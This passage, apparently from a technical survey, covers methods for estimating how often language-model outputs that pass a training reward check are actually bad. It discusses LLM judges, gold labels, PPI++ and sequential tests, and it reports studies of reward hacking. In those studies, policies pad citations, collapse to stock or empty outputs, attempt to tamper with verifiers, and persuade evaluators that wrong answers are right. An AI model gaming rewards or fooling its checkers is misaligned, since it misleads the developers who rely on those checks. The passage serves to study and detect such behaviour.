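Setting λ to 1 gives the difference estimator, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. *PPI++* chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. In the example with 1% disagreement, that λ is about 0.73 and lowers the standard error from 0.46 to 0.42 points. In large samples, the best λ is never worse than using gold labels alone. In small samples, the developer has to estimate λ from a few bad passes, and Choi and colleagues cite two 2025 studies in which this added substantial uncertainty.

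Small samples can also make the interval around a difference estimate too narrow. If the judge and the experts agree on all 500 passes, the estimated variance of D is zero, and the interval reflects only the noise in the judge's rate. By the rule of three, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as 0.6%, so the bad share could differ from the judge's figure by up to 0.6 percentage points.

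### How many gold labels a judge can save

With unlimited judge labels and the best λ, the variance is q(1 − q)(1 − ρ²)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. The judge can therefore reduce the number of gold labels needed by at most a fraction ρ². When bad passes are rare, ρ² is close to the judge's recall multiplied by its *precision*, the share of its flags that are right. The judge with 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate has a precision of 31% when 1% of passes are bad. It reduces the number of gold labels needed by about 27%, from 6,100 to about 4,400.

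Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is less precise than the difference estimator unless the judge is perfect. They also prove that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as either, and that no method using only these labels can do better in large samples. In terms of ρ², their formula for the Rogan–Gladen variance is q(1 − q)(1 − ρ²)/(ρ²n), so the Rogan–Gladen estimator is more precise than using gold labels alone only if ρ² is more than one half.

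The table gives standard errors in percentage points, assuming that 1% of passes are bad, 1,000 randomly chosen passes have gold labels, and a judge with 90% recall provides unlimited labels.

| Method | Judge with a 2% false-alarm rate | Judge with a 0.2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gold labels alone | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Difference estimator | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.27 | 0.16 |

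Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can't save more than half of the gold labels. A simple count shows why when bad passes are rare. Suppose 100 passes are bad and the judge catches t of them, so it misses 100 − t. If it is no more accurate than the model, it makes at least 100 mistakes in total, so it must also flag at least t good passes. At least half of its flags are then wrong, so its precision is at most 50%. Recall multiplied by precision, which is roughly the share of gold labels saved when bad passes are rare, therefore can't exceed one half.

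In an audit of passes, a judge can save more than half of the gold labels only if its accuracy exceeds the share of passes that are good, which may be much higher than the policy's accuracy on all outputs. If 1% of passes are bad, the judge must be right on more than 99% of them. At the threshold used earlier, DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 55% of a small policy's bad programs with 5% false alarms, which would save about 21% of the labels if 7% of passes were bad. It caught 11% of the bad programs it wrote itself, which would save less than 1%.

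The limit applies when the developer has to learn the judge's error rates from the same gold labels. Shen and colleagues show that if r and f were known exactly, adding judge labels could reduce the variance as far as the developer liked. But if the assumed rates are slightly wrong, the bias doesn't shrink with more labels. Shen and colleagues propose estimating q, r and f together but restricting r and f to a plausible range, by default the middle 75% of a Bayesian estimate from the gold labels. This accepts a small bias in return for less variance.

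On two real datasets, one of toxic comments and one of unsafe answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Fitting the rates separately for passes where the judge was more confident and those where it was less confident brought the reduction to more than 30% in the best case, when gold labels were scarce. Shen and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover using the same gold labels both to set the range and to fit the model.

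### When direct auditing wins

The 2025 and 2026 papers on judge-based estimates mostly test common events rather than rare ones. Chen and colleagues simulated 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. True rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judges were right 60% to 80% of the time on each class. Intervals from all the corrected methods had roughly their nominal coverage, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when the judge was right 60% of the time. With 20 human labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were also noticeably biased. Lee and colleagues simulated true rates from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, so they tested nothing between 0 and 5%. With 200 calibration labels, their interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate tested.

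Chen and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models. They kept 10% of the votes as calibration labels, which left between 41 and 49 per comparison, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The average 90% intervals had these widths:

| Method | Width of the interval, in points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and equivalent methods | 27 to 30 |
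| Difference estimator | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

By the ordinary formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges appear to have saved no human labels on these data. Relying on the judges without correction was also misleading, because in several comparisons the judge's uncorrected interval never contained the true rate.

Lee and colleagues work out when a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than using the same number of human labels directly. With plentiful labels and a judge that makes both kinds of error at the same rate, the bad share must be at least 17% if the error rate is 10%, 6.3% if it is 5%, and 1.04% if it is 1%. So at low error rates, the judge's error rate must again be below the share of bad outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though the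 strongest, such as Claude Opus 4.6, came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

In a larger test by Choi and colleagues, eight models answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and judged one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Using the judge took fewer human labels than direct auditing in only 6 pairs, and in none on 1,000 questions with images from MMMU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as direct auditing. GPT-5.5 was right on about 81% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. The judge helped most when GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. For that pair, direct auditing needed 1.45 times as many labels as using the judge.

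These counts favor the judge because they leave out the price of its calls and are based on the developer picking the ideal mix of right and wrong answers for calibration without paying to find them. Once Choi and colleagues added the price of the calls, the judge saved money in the six favorable pairs only if a human label cost more than a break-even figure, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Ten minutes of an expert's time on a program probably costs more than most of those figures, so in such audits the number of human labels matters more than the price of judging.

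However, both comparisons use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which improves on the direct estimate only when ρ² is above one half. PPI++ could have achieved some saving on the other pairs. When only a few percent of outputs are bad and the judge is of ordinary quality, that saving is likely to be small, and a developer with a few hundred gold labels loses little by reporting the direct estimate.

### Error rates from one policy applied to another

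Gold labels are expensive, so a developer may want to calibrate a judge at one checkpoint and reuse the result later. The methods differ in what they assume stays the same. Lee and colleagues describe these assumptions and show that, of the five estimators they compare, only the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when the true rate changes but the judge's recall and false-alarm rate do not. The difference estimator assumes that the average gap between judge and gold label is unchanged. *Conditional calibration* assumes that the judge's flags and approvals are right as often as before.

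Suppose the developer calibrates the judge when 1% of passes are bad, and the judge has 90% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate. Later in training, 10% of passes are bad. The table gives the average estimate at the later checkpoint, with and without a change in the judge's recall.

| Method, with the old calibration | Recall still 90% | Recall down to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate, uncorrected | 10.8% | 6.8% |
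| Rogan–Gladen | 10.0% | 5.5% |
| Difference estimator | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| Conditional calibration | 3.5% | 2.2% |

Conditional calibration fails badly even when the judge hasn't changed, because it assumes that only 31% of flags are right, which is true when 1% of outputs are bad but not when 10% are. If the judge's recall falls, every method misses much of the increase in bad outputs. Training can lower recall, since policies trained against imperfect rewards have become better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers are right.

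Data from Chen and colleagues suggest that error rates can vary even among finished models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people in 74% of the cases where they preferred Gemini 2.5 Flash to Claude Opus 4, but in only 44% of the cases where they preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4. Each figure is based on only about 25 votes, so some of the difference may be chance.

Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups of outputs, such as short and long answers, and then combining the results. This handles a change in the mixture of groups, but not a kind of output that didn't exist at the time of calibration. Calibrating early can also leave few examples of some groups. The answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied grew much longer during training, so the early ones would have included few of the later length.

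The same problem can occur within one checkpoint if the calibration passes come from a different mix of groups than the audit. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of good passes in a risky group that makes up 5% of the log, and 0.5% of good passes in the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 1%, but a calibration set with equal numbers from each group gives about 5% unless the developer weights the results. Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the validation items with the same random rule as the main sample and applying the same weights.

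For a training run, the safest calibration set is a random sample of passes from the checkpoint that the developer wants to measure. The difference estimator and PPI++ are then valid even if the judge's error rates have changed. To check for such a change, the developer can still compare the judge's recall and false-alarm rate on the old calibration data with those on the new sample.

### Mistakes in the gold labels

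All these corrections assume that the gold labels are correct. If the experts make mistakes, the first formula in this section applies to them too, with their own recall and false-alarm rate. Choi and colleagues show that a developer who knows those two rates can correct for the experts' mistakes in the same way. The developer has to estimate the rates from passes whose true status has been settled more carefully, for example through adjudication by several experts, and uncertainty in the rates adds to the uncertainty of the result. Without such passes or repeated labels, one imperfect label per output generally can't identify the true share of bad passes, however many outputs the experts label.

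Repeated labels reveal experts' random mistakes, because independent experts will disagree about those passes, but they can't reveal a fault that none of the experts recognizes. Suppose 3% of a policy's programs that pass the gate are bad, and a third of those are bad only because of a subtle security flaw that the experts don't know to look for. A direct audit, the Rogan–Gladen correction and the difference estimator all converge to 2%, and more labels only narrow the interval around that wrong figure.

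Calibration can even remove evidence of faults that the experts miss. If the judge recognizes a security flaw and the experts don't, its correct flags count as false alarms, and the difference estimator subtracts them from the judge's rate. Choi and colleagues describe a way to recover the judge's true error rates from imperfect human labels, but it requires known human error rates and a judge whose mistakes are independent of the humans' mistakes among outputs with the same true verdict. Persuasive wrong answers violate that condition because they can fool both.

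A developer can recover some of this evidence by showing the experts the judge's reasons and having them recheck the passes that they approved but the judge flagged. For code, the most useful reason is an input on which the program fails. Correcting labels only in these cases can raise the estimated bad share but never lower it, so the developer should also have the experts recheck the passes that they labelled bad but the judge approved, along with a random sample of those on which they and the judge agreed. If the experts and the judge both missed a fault, nothing singles out that pass for rechecking, and the same experts will usually miss the fault again.

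## How is the bad share followed from one training step to the next?

To follow the bad share through a run, the developer measures it on a random sample of passes at each of several checkpoints and compares the results. For robots, Wan and colleagues recommend giving the attempts that the training verifier passed at each checkpoint to a panel of verifiers the policy never trained against, and reporting the fraction the panel rejects. The policy, the prompts, the gate and the judge can all change between measurements. To see the effect of changes in the policy, the developer has to keep the other three fixed or record when they change.

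### What to sample and what to freeze

The easiest outputs to use are those from training, which already exist and are the ones that earned reward. But each step draws its own batch of prompts. With 32 prompts to a step, a few prompts with poor tests can double that step's bad share even if the policy hasn't changed. Alternatively, every checkpoint can generate new answers to the same fixed set of prompts. This keeps the tasks the same across checkpoints, but it requires generating more outputs and misses any shortcut that works only on prompts outside the set.

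The two kinds of sample can give very different results. In the main medical run of *Rubric Dropout*, the gate awarded 98% of the maximum score on training prompts late in the run but at most about 72% on a fixed set of test prompts. Outputs on test prompts show how far the policy's habits carry over to new questions, but estimating how much of the rewarded material is bad requires training outputs. A developer with enough labels for only one kind should sample the training log, compute the bad share for each type of prompt, and average the shares using weights fixed throughout the run.

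The developer can also count either all passes or only new ones, meaning passes on prompts the previous checkpoint failed. Suppose 600 of 1,000 fixed prompts pass at one checkpoint, and 12 of those passes are bad. At the next checkpoint, those 600 results are unchanged and 30 more prompts pass, 15 of them wrongly. The bad share of all passes rises from 2% to 4.3%, while the bad share of new passes is 50%. The new-pass figure shows a change sooner and needs only 30 labels. Like Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate, it also exaggerates the problem, because a borderline prompt can switch between passing and failing repeatedly. To measure this effect, the developer can have one checkpoint answer every prompt twice. Some prompts will fail the first time and pass the second without any training in between, and the bad share of those passes is the baseline for the new-pass figure.

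The judge's version, instructions and sampling settings have to stay the same for the whole series. Suppose 2% of passes are bad, and the judge rejects 90% of those and 2% of the good passes, which comes to 3.8% of all passes. If the provider updates the model and the false-alarm rate becomes 4%, the judge rejects 5.7%, a rise of half with no change in the policy. To detect such shifts, the developer stores a few hundred outputs from early in the run and sends them to the judge again at every checkpoint. Since the outputs are identical each time, a lasting shift in their verdicts must come from the judge. If the judge has to change, the new one should grade all the earlier samples again.

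### A steady share and a growing count

The number of bad passes can rise even when the bad share stays constant. Suppose a run produces 1,000 outputs per step and 10% of passes are bad throughout. If 30% of outputs pass early on and 90% pass near the end, bad passes rise from 30 per step to 90. A model deployed from the end of the run then produces three times as many outputs that look right but are wrong as one from early in the run.

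GRPO gives each pass less weight as passes become more common. In a group where 30% of outputs pass, each pass gets a score of +1.53, and in a group where 90% pass, each gets +0.33. The total push toward bad passes therefore falls from 30 × 1.53 = 46 to 90 × 0.33 = 30, even though the number of bad passes triples from 30 to 90.

### Labels needed to see a change

Let q₁ and q₂ be the bad shares at two checkpoints. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level, each checkpoint needs about

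n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²

correct, independent labels. The 1.96 keeps the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% power. For a rise from 1% to 2%, this is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 labels per checkpoint.

| Change in the bad share | Labels per checkpoint |
|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 23,500 |
| 1% to 1.5% | 7,700 |
| 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% to 5% | 280 |
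| 10% to 20% | 200 |

With 300 labels at each checkpoint, a doubling of the bad share from 1% to 2% has only about a 17% chance of being statistically significant, so such an audit will usually find no significant change whether or not the share has doubled. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints helps. If the verdicts on a prompt at the two checkpoints have a correlation of 0.5, about 1,200 labels per checkpoint are enough to detect the doubling, provided the prompts' outputs pass the check at both.

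The developer can also spread the same 4,600 labels over the whole run and pool them. The table gives the chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% under three plans.

| How the share rises | 2,300 labels at each end | Spread evenly, first half against second | Spread evenly, straight-line trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadily through the run | 80% | 29% | 36% |
| All at once, halfway | 80% | 80% | 68% |
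| All at once, before the last tenth | 80% | 10% | 17% |

Labeling only the two ends of the run does best here because the share in every row ends higher than it began. But it doesn't show when the share changed, and it misses a share that rises and then falls back. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which a policy tries to tamper with its verifier, fails, stops trying, and later succeeds. Because the log keeps every pass, the developer can label the two ends first and, if their shares differ, label the middle, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. Five rounds of halving locate a change in a 600-step run to within 20 steps.

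A trend model is more flexible than a comparison of halves. A common one sets the log odds that a pass is bad equal to a constant, plus a slope times the training step, plus a term for each type of prompt. The prompt-type terms keep a change in the mix of prompts from looking like a trend. Errors cluster by prompt, so the confidence interval for the slope should come from resampling whole prompts, as in Zhang's audit. Because the model assumes that log odds change linearly with the training step, it fits a slow drift but badly misfits a sudden jump.

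### Repeated looks

A developer who monitors a run as it happens tests for a change in the bad share at every checkpoint. If the share never changes, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one false alarm. Comparing every checkpoint with the first one lowers that chance to about 42%, because the tests share data. Dividing the 5% equally among the 20 tests keeps the overall chance at 5% or less, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% then takes about 4,400 labels per checkpoint instead of 2,300.

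That correction requires choosing the number of tests in advance, but a *confidence sequence* does not. It is a series of intervals, one after each label, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, however often the developer checks the results. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the developer checks the results once, at a planned point. Wan and colleagues note that tests that stay valid when the person running them chooses when to stop are standard outside robotics.

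The construction works like a fair bet. To test whether the bad share is at most 1%, the developer starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 2 for every bad pass and by 0.98/0.99 for every good one. Each factor is the probability of that label if the share is 2%, divided by its probability if the share is 1%. If the share is 1%, the average factor is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 0.98/0.99 = 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the score after every label and raise the alarm if it reaches 20. If the true share is 2%, this takes 800 to 900 labels on average. Running similar bets against every possible share, and keeping the shares that no bet has ruled out, gives a confidence sequence.

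The limit on false alarms holds even if the bad share changes, as long as it never exceeds 1%. But a long stretch with a low share delays a later alarm. After 5,000 labels at a share of 0.5%, the score is so small that a jump to 2% takes more than 9,000 further labels to detect. Starting a new bet at each checkpoint shortens this delay. With 20 checkpoints and an alarm level of 400 instead of 20, the total chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%, and the alarm detects a jump to 2% after about 1,600 labels.

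### A gate and a stronger judge every 20 steps

Few studies publish a full series of estimates of the bad share during training. *Rubric Dropout* trained Qwen3-8B on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the gate, grading answers against a rubric. Every 20 steps, the policy answered a fixed set of held-out prompts, 1,000 for medicine and 368 for science. Both the gate and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded these answers. Sonnet costs about 20 times as much per token as the gate, so it could grade these samples but not every training output.

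On medicine, both scores rose until about step 240, when the judge's score peaked at 31.2%. The judge's score then declined while the gate's score rose to 72%, and the gap widened from 29 to 44 points. On science, the judge's score fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

The paper also tracks the *overclaim fraction*, the share of all criteria that the gate credits and the judge rejects. This is the joint probability that a criterion passes and the pass is bad, so it can grow even when the bad share of passes doesn't. Dividing it by the gate's pass rate gives the bad share, according to the judge. The table gives this share at step 600 for ordinary training and for the paper's proposed remedy, which leaves a random half or so of each rubric's criteria out of the reward at every step so that no single criterion always counts toward it.

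| Run | Criteria the gate credits | Overclaim fraction | Share of credits the judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 87.7% | 41.5% | 47% |
| Medicine, half dropped | 87.1% | 37.9% | 44% |
| Science, full rubric | 89.5% | 43.4% | 48% |
| Science, half dropped | 88.3% | 34.7% | 39% |

The two science runs have nearly the same gate pass rates, but the judge rejects nine percentage points more of the credited outputs in one than in the other. Each row comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be chance.

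### Can a frozen judge create the divergence?

The judge in that study isn't ground truth, but the paper argues that this matters less than it seems, because a fixed bias shifts the judge's whole curve by a constant and so can't make it fall while the gate's curve rises. The argument holds if the bias is the same for every output. Freezing a judge guarantees only that the same output keeps getting the same verdict. A frozen judge that is biased against long answers will score a policy lower as the policy's answers get longer.

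The formula for the share of passes that a judge rejects, a = rq + f(1 − q), shows what can happen when the recall r or the false-alarm rate f depends on the outputs. In every row below, the early checkpoint has a bad share of 5%, a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%.

| What changes by the late checkpoint | Judge rejects, early | Judge rejects, late |
|---|---|---|
| Bad share doubles to 10% | 6.4% | 10.8% |
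| False-alarm rate rises to 10%, bad share stays at 5% | 6.4% | 14.0% |
| Bad share doubles to 10%, recall falls to 45% | 6.4% | 6.3% |

The second row shows a divergence with no increase in bad passes. In the third, the bad share doubles while the judge's curve stays flat. *Rubric Dropout* says in its limitations that its claims don't hold under a bias that depends on the distribution of outputs.

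If such a bias explained the whole fall in the science scores, the judge would have had to start rejecting about a third of the criteria the answers met, which is hard to believe without some visible cause. On medicine, the judge's scores averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, a tenth below the peak, and a modest change in how it scored templated answers could account for that. The paper's other evidence comes from the outputs. Late answers from the ordinary runs consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and the remedy helped most on criteria that ask for substance. In science, every late answer also hit the length limit, so some of the fall there may come from answers being cut off, which is a real loss of quality but a different problem from the gate being too easy to pass.

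Gold labels at an early and a late checkpoint would show whether the false-alarm rate has changed. Roughly 150 good passes at each are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 10%. Missed bad outputs are harder to notice, because the gold judge may share a weakness with the training judge, and then both judges' scores can rise together. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which training against judges that reason before grading produced outputs that also fooled the gold judge, with an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

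### Exact truth at every step

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of an imperfect judge by using a task where a computer can calculate the truth. In the task, access rules decide whether to allow or block an action by an AI agent, such as sending an email that contains personal data. Ten features describe each request, with only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. The model being trained, which has 4 billion parameters, reads the request, the rules and the decision, then writes a few sentences explaining why the rules led to that decision. The true score is high when the explanation cites the features that matter and leaves out the rest.

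Each run lasted 150 steps with eight explanations per step. A weakened verifier supplied the reward, while the exact verifier scored every explanation only for measurement. Most of the scores are graded rather than pass or fail, so the study measures the gap between the two verifiers' average scores instead of a bad share. The true score was 0.731 before training, and two runs that trained on it directly reached 0.838 and 0.905. Training against weakened verifiers produced four patterns, and the table shows one run of each.

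| Pattern | Weakness of the verifier | Weakened verifier's last training-time score | True score on 96 held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | Asks only whether the cited features suffice to fix the decision | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| Starvation | Checks only that the explanation states the right decision | 1.000 | 0.714 |
| Dilution | Misreads each feature's citation 15% of the time, at random | 0.515 | 0.678 |
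| No harm | Works from a rule list with one rule missing | 0.619 | 0.875 |

In the padding run, the weakened verifier could not penalize irrelevant features, and the policy learned to cite more of them, from 6.0 per explanation in the first 20 steps to 7.5 in the last 20. The gap between the two scores appeared in the first steps and then widened. The number of citations rose above the range of the unaffected runs within the first third of training, but the explanations stayed an ordinary length, so a developer monitoring length would have missed the change.

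In the starved run, all eight explanations received the same reward at 137 of the 150 steps, so GRPO did not change the policy at those steps. Random misreading of citations weakened the training signal at every step, but the policy was better by the end than the noisy verifier's scores suggested. The verifier with a missing rule scored explanations far too low but mostly ranked them correctly, and the policy improved about as much as with the exact score.

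Harmful runs differed from harmless ones in the direction of the true score over time. The weakened verifiers' final scores did not reveal the harm, since the true score had fallen in both runs with the highest final score, 1.000. The size of the gap was also a poor guide, because the run that did no harm ended with a gap of 0.31.

With only eight labels per step, the measured bad share is noisy even if every label is correct, and Arunkumar and colleagues plot averages over ten steps. With the padding verifier, the policy lost an average of 0.218 compared with training on the exact score. In ten runs with different software and two different models, the policy lost ground in every run, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, and several planned attempts to explain the difference failed. A test before training measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it scored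 too high or too low, and the results indicated which pattern to expect. The formula linking these results to the size of the loss came after the first set of runs, and its constants did not fit the second set.

### Collapses, and the interval that would catch them

Some runs change too fast to show a trend. Gupta and Joshi report that a policy trained against a judge that favored stock openings ended up writing "Thought Process:" as 94.26% of its outputs. In another study, 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, which were locked in within about 170 steps. Lock-in may happen because, as in the starved run, identical rewards stop the updates, so nothing pulls the policy back.

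To see what sampling interval would catch such a collapse, suppose the odds of the accepted pattern grow by a constant factor per step and take it from 0.1% of outputs to 99% in 170 steps. The odds then double about every ten steps. A developer who takes a reading when the pattern is at 0.5% sees the following at the next readings:

| Interval between readings | Next reading | The one after |
|---|---|---|
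| 20 steps | 1.9% | 7% |
| 50 steps | 13% | 81% |
| 100 steps | 81% | nearly 100% |

The pattern takes about 45 steps to grow from 5% to 50%, so measuring every 40 steps always gives at least one reading in that range. Real growth is less regular. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted judge biases, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset in five of the six runs that went wrong. Readings every 20 to 50 steps would catch that rise. Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task moved faster, with a miss rate near 100% by step 50. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the same work, substituting a perfect verifier at every tenth step prevented a plateau but not a collapse, and that preventing a collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step. Those substitutions changed the reward, so they don't directly show how often to measure, but they do show how quickly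 a faulty gate can do damage.

A collapse affects so many outputs that a few labels are enough to detect it. If the pattern appears in 7% of outputs, 30 labels have an 89% chance of including it. For detecting a collapse, 30 labels every 20 steps are much better than 600 labels every 400 steps, although the total is the same. Between audits, the share of outputs with the same opening words, the share that are exact duplicates, and the average length can be tracked without labels and used to trigger an extra audit. Any of the three would have flagged both collapses, but none would have flagged the padding of citations. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choices are, as a sign of health.

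Comparing checkpoints matters more than reading any one of them closely. Wang and colleagues gave a language-model agent the training logs, but not the planted bias or the clean scores, and had it contrast early and late outputs and then narrow down when the change happened. The best version came within 16 steps of the reference onset in five runs and missed by 82 in the sixth. Monitors that judged each step in isolation found nothing in three of the six runs. The reference onset is a convention, defined as the first step at which both the gap between the scores and the frequency of the shortcut exceed set thresholds. Across 12 pairs of thresholds, it ranged from step 68 to 79 in one run and from step 301 to 443 in another.

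### Why some shares rise and others don't

Published results differ on whether the bad share rises during training. The share of new credits that were wrong rose with Mahmoud and colleagues' weak gates but stayed flat with Zhang's leaky test suites. In another case that Gupta and Joshi summarize, reward and correctness diverged from about step 250 under a deterministic checker for logic puzzles.

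Part of the difference is how easily the policy can produce the error. For the planted triggers in Egashira and colleagues' work, the loss of accuracy followed the extra reward the trigger earned multiplied by how often the untrained policy already produced it. A trigger that worked only half the time was never exploited. Wang and colleagues add that shortcuts took hold sooner if they tended to accompany good answers early in training, because reinforcing the answers also reinforced the shortcuts. The one bias that spread slowly after onset required a rigid format, which the untrained model produced only 66% of the time when told to.

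How the bad share changes probably also depends on whether one trick works on every prompt. An empty output or a stock opening passes on any prompt, so every batch reinforces it. *Rubric Dropout* makes this point about rubrics that repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized" across prompts. A wrong program that passes three weak tests normally works only for that task, so the policy has to find a new one for the next task. This would explain why Zhang's bad share stayed flat while the share in the judges' runs did not, but no study has varied this factor alone.

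Whether a run collapses also depends on chance. When five of ten seeds collapse, a developer who runs the experiment once sees a healthy run half the time. Zhang's main comparison used five seeds, and five flat runs rule out only collapse probabilities above 45%, at 95% confidence. A flat series is therefore good evidence about its own run but weaker evidence about the gate.

### After a patch

When an audit finds bad passes, the developer usually repairs the check. The old estimate then no longer applies, because the repaired check immediately rejects outputs that the old one accepted. Rerunning the repaired check on the audited outputs doesn't give the new bad share, because the developer used those outputs to design the repair.

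Suppose auditors label 300 passes and find six bad ones, two with the same bug and four with a different bug each. The developer fixes all five bugs and reruns the gate, which now rejects all six. Recounting the bad passes in this sample would give a bad share of zero, which is too low because it misses bugs that no auditor has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed an estimator that accounts for them. The share of passes with unseen bugs is about the number of bugs seen exactly once, divided by the sample size, which here is 4/300, or 1.3%. The bad share was about 2% before the fixes, so they removed perhaps a third of the bad passes. The estimate is rough because the sample has so few bad passes.

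Training after a repair to the check changes the population of outputs again, because the policy can now exploit only the errors that remain. Gupta and Joshi describe a defense that retrains a judge on the trigger phrases it had wrongly accepted. Over ten seeds, this cut the average number of false acceptances during training from 655 to 42, and it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred across two datasets. A new search then found phrases that the retrained judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A repair can also make the check reject good outputs. When a language model wrote repair tests for software tasks, 61.9% of the tests were defective and rejected the known correct patch. Such a repair lowers the pass rate and removes good passes, so the bad share can rise even as the number of bad passes falls.

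The developer should therefore log the check's version with every verdict and start a new series after each patch. A regression test on stored outputs shows only the patch's effect at the time it was made. Later estimates need a new random sample of passing outputs from the patched run, with new gold labels and a new calibration of the judge. Labels from before the patch should be left out of the new average. Wan and colleagues write that, for robot verifiers, a correction made once stops holding after the next round of training.
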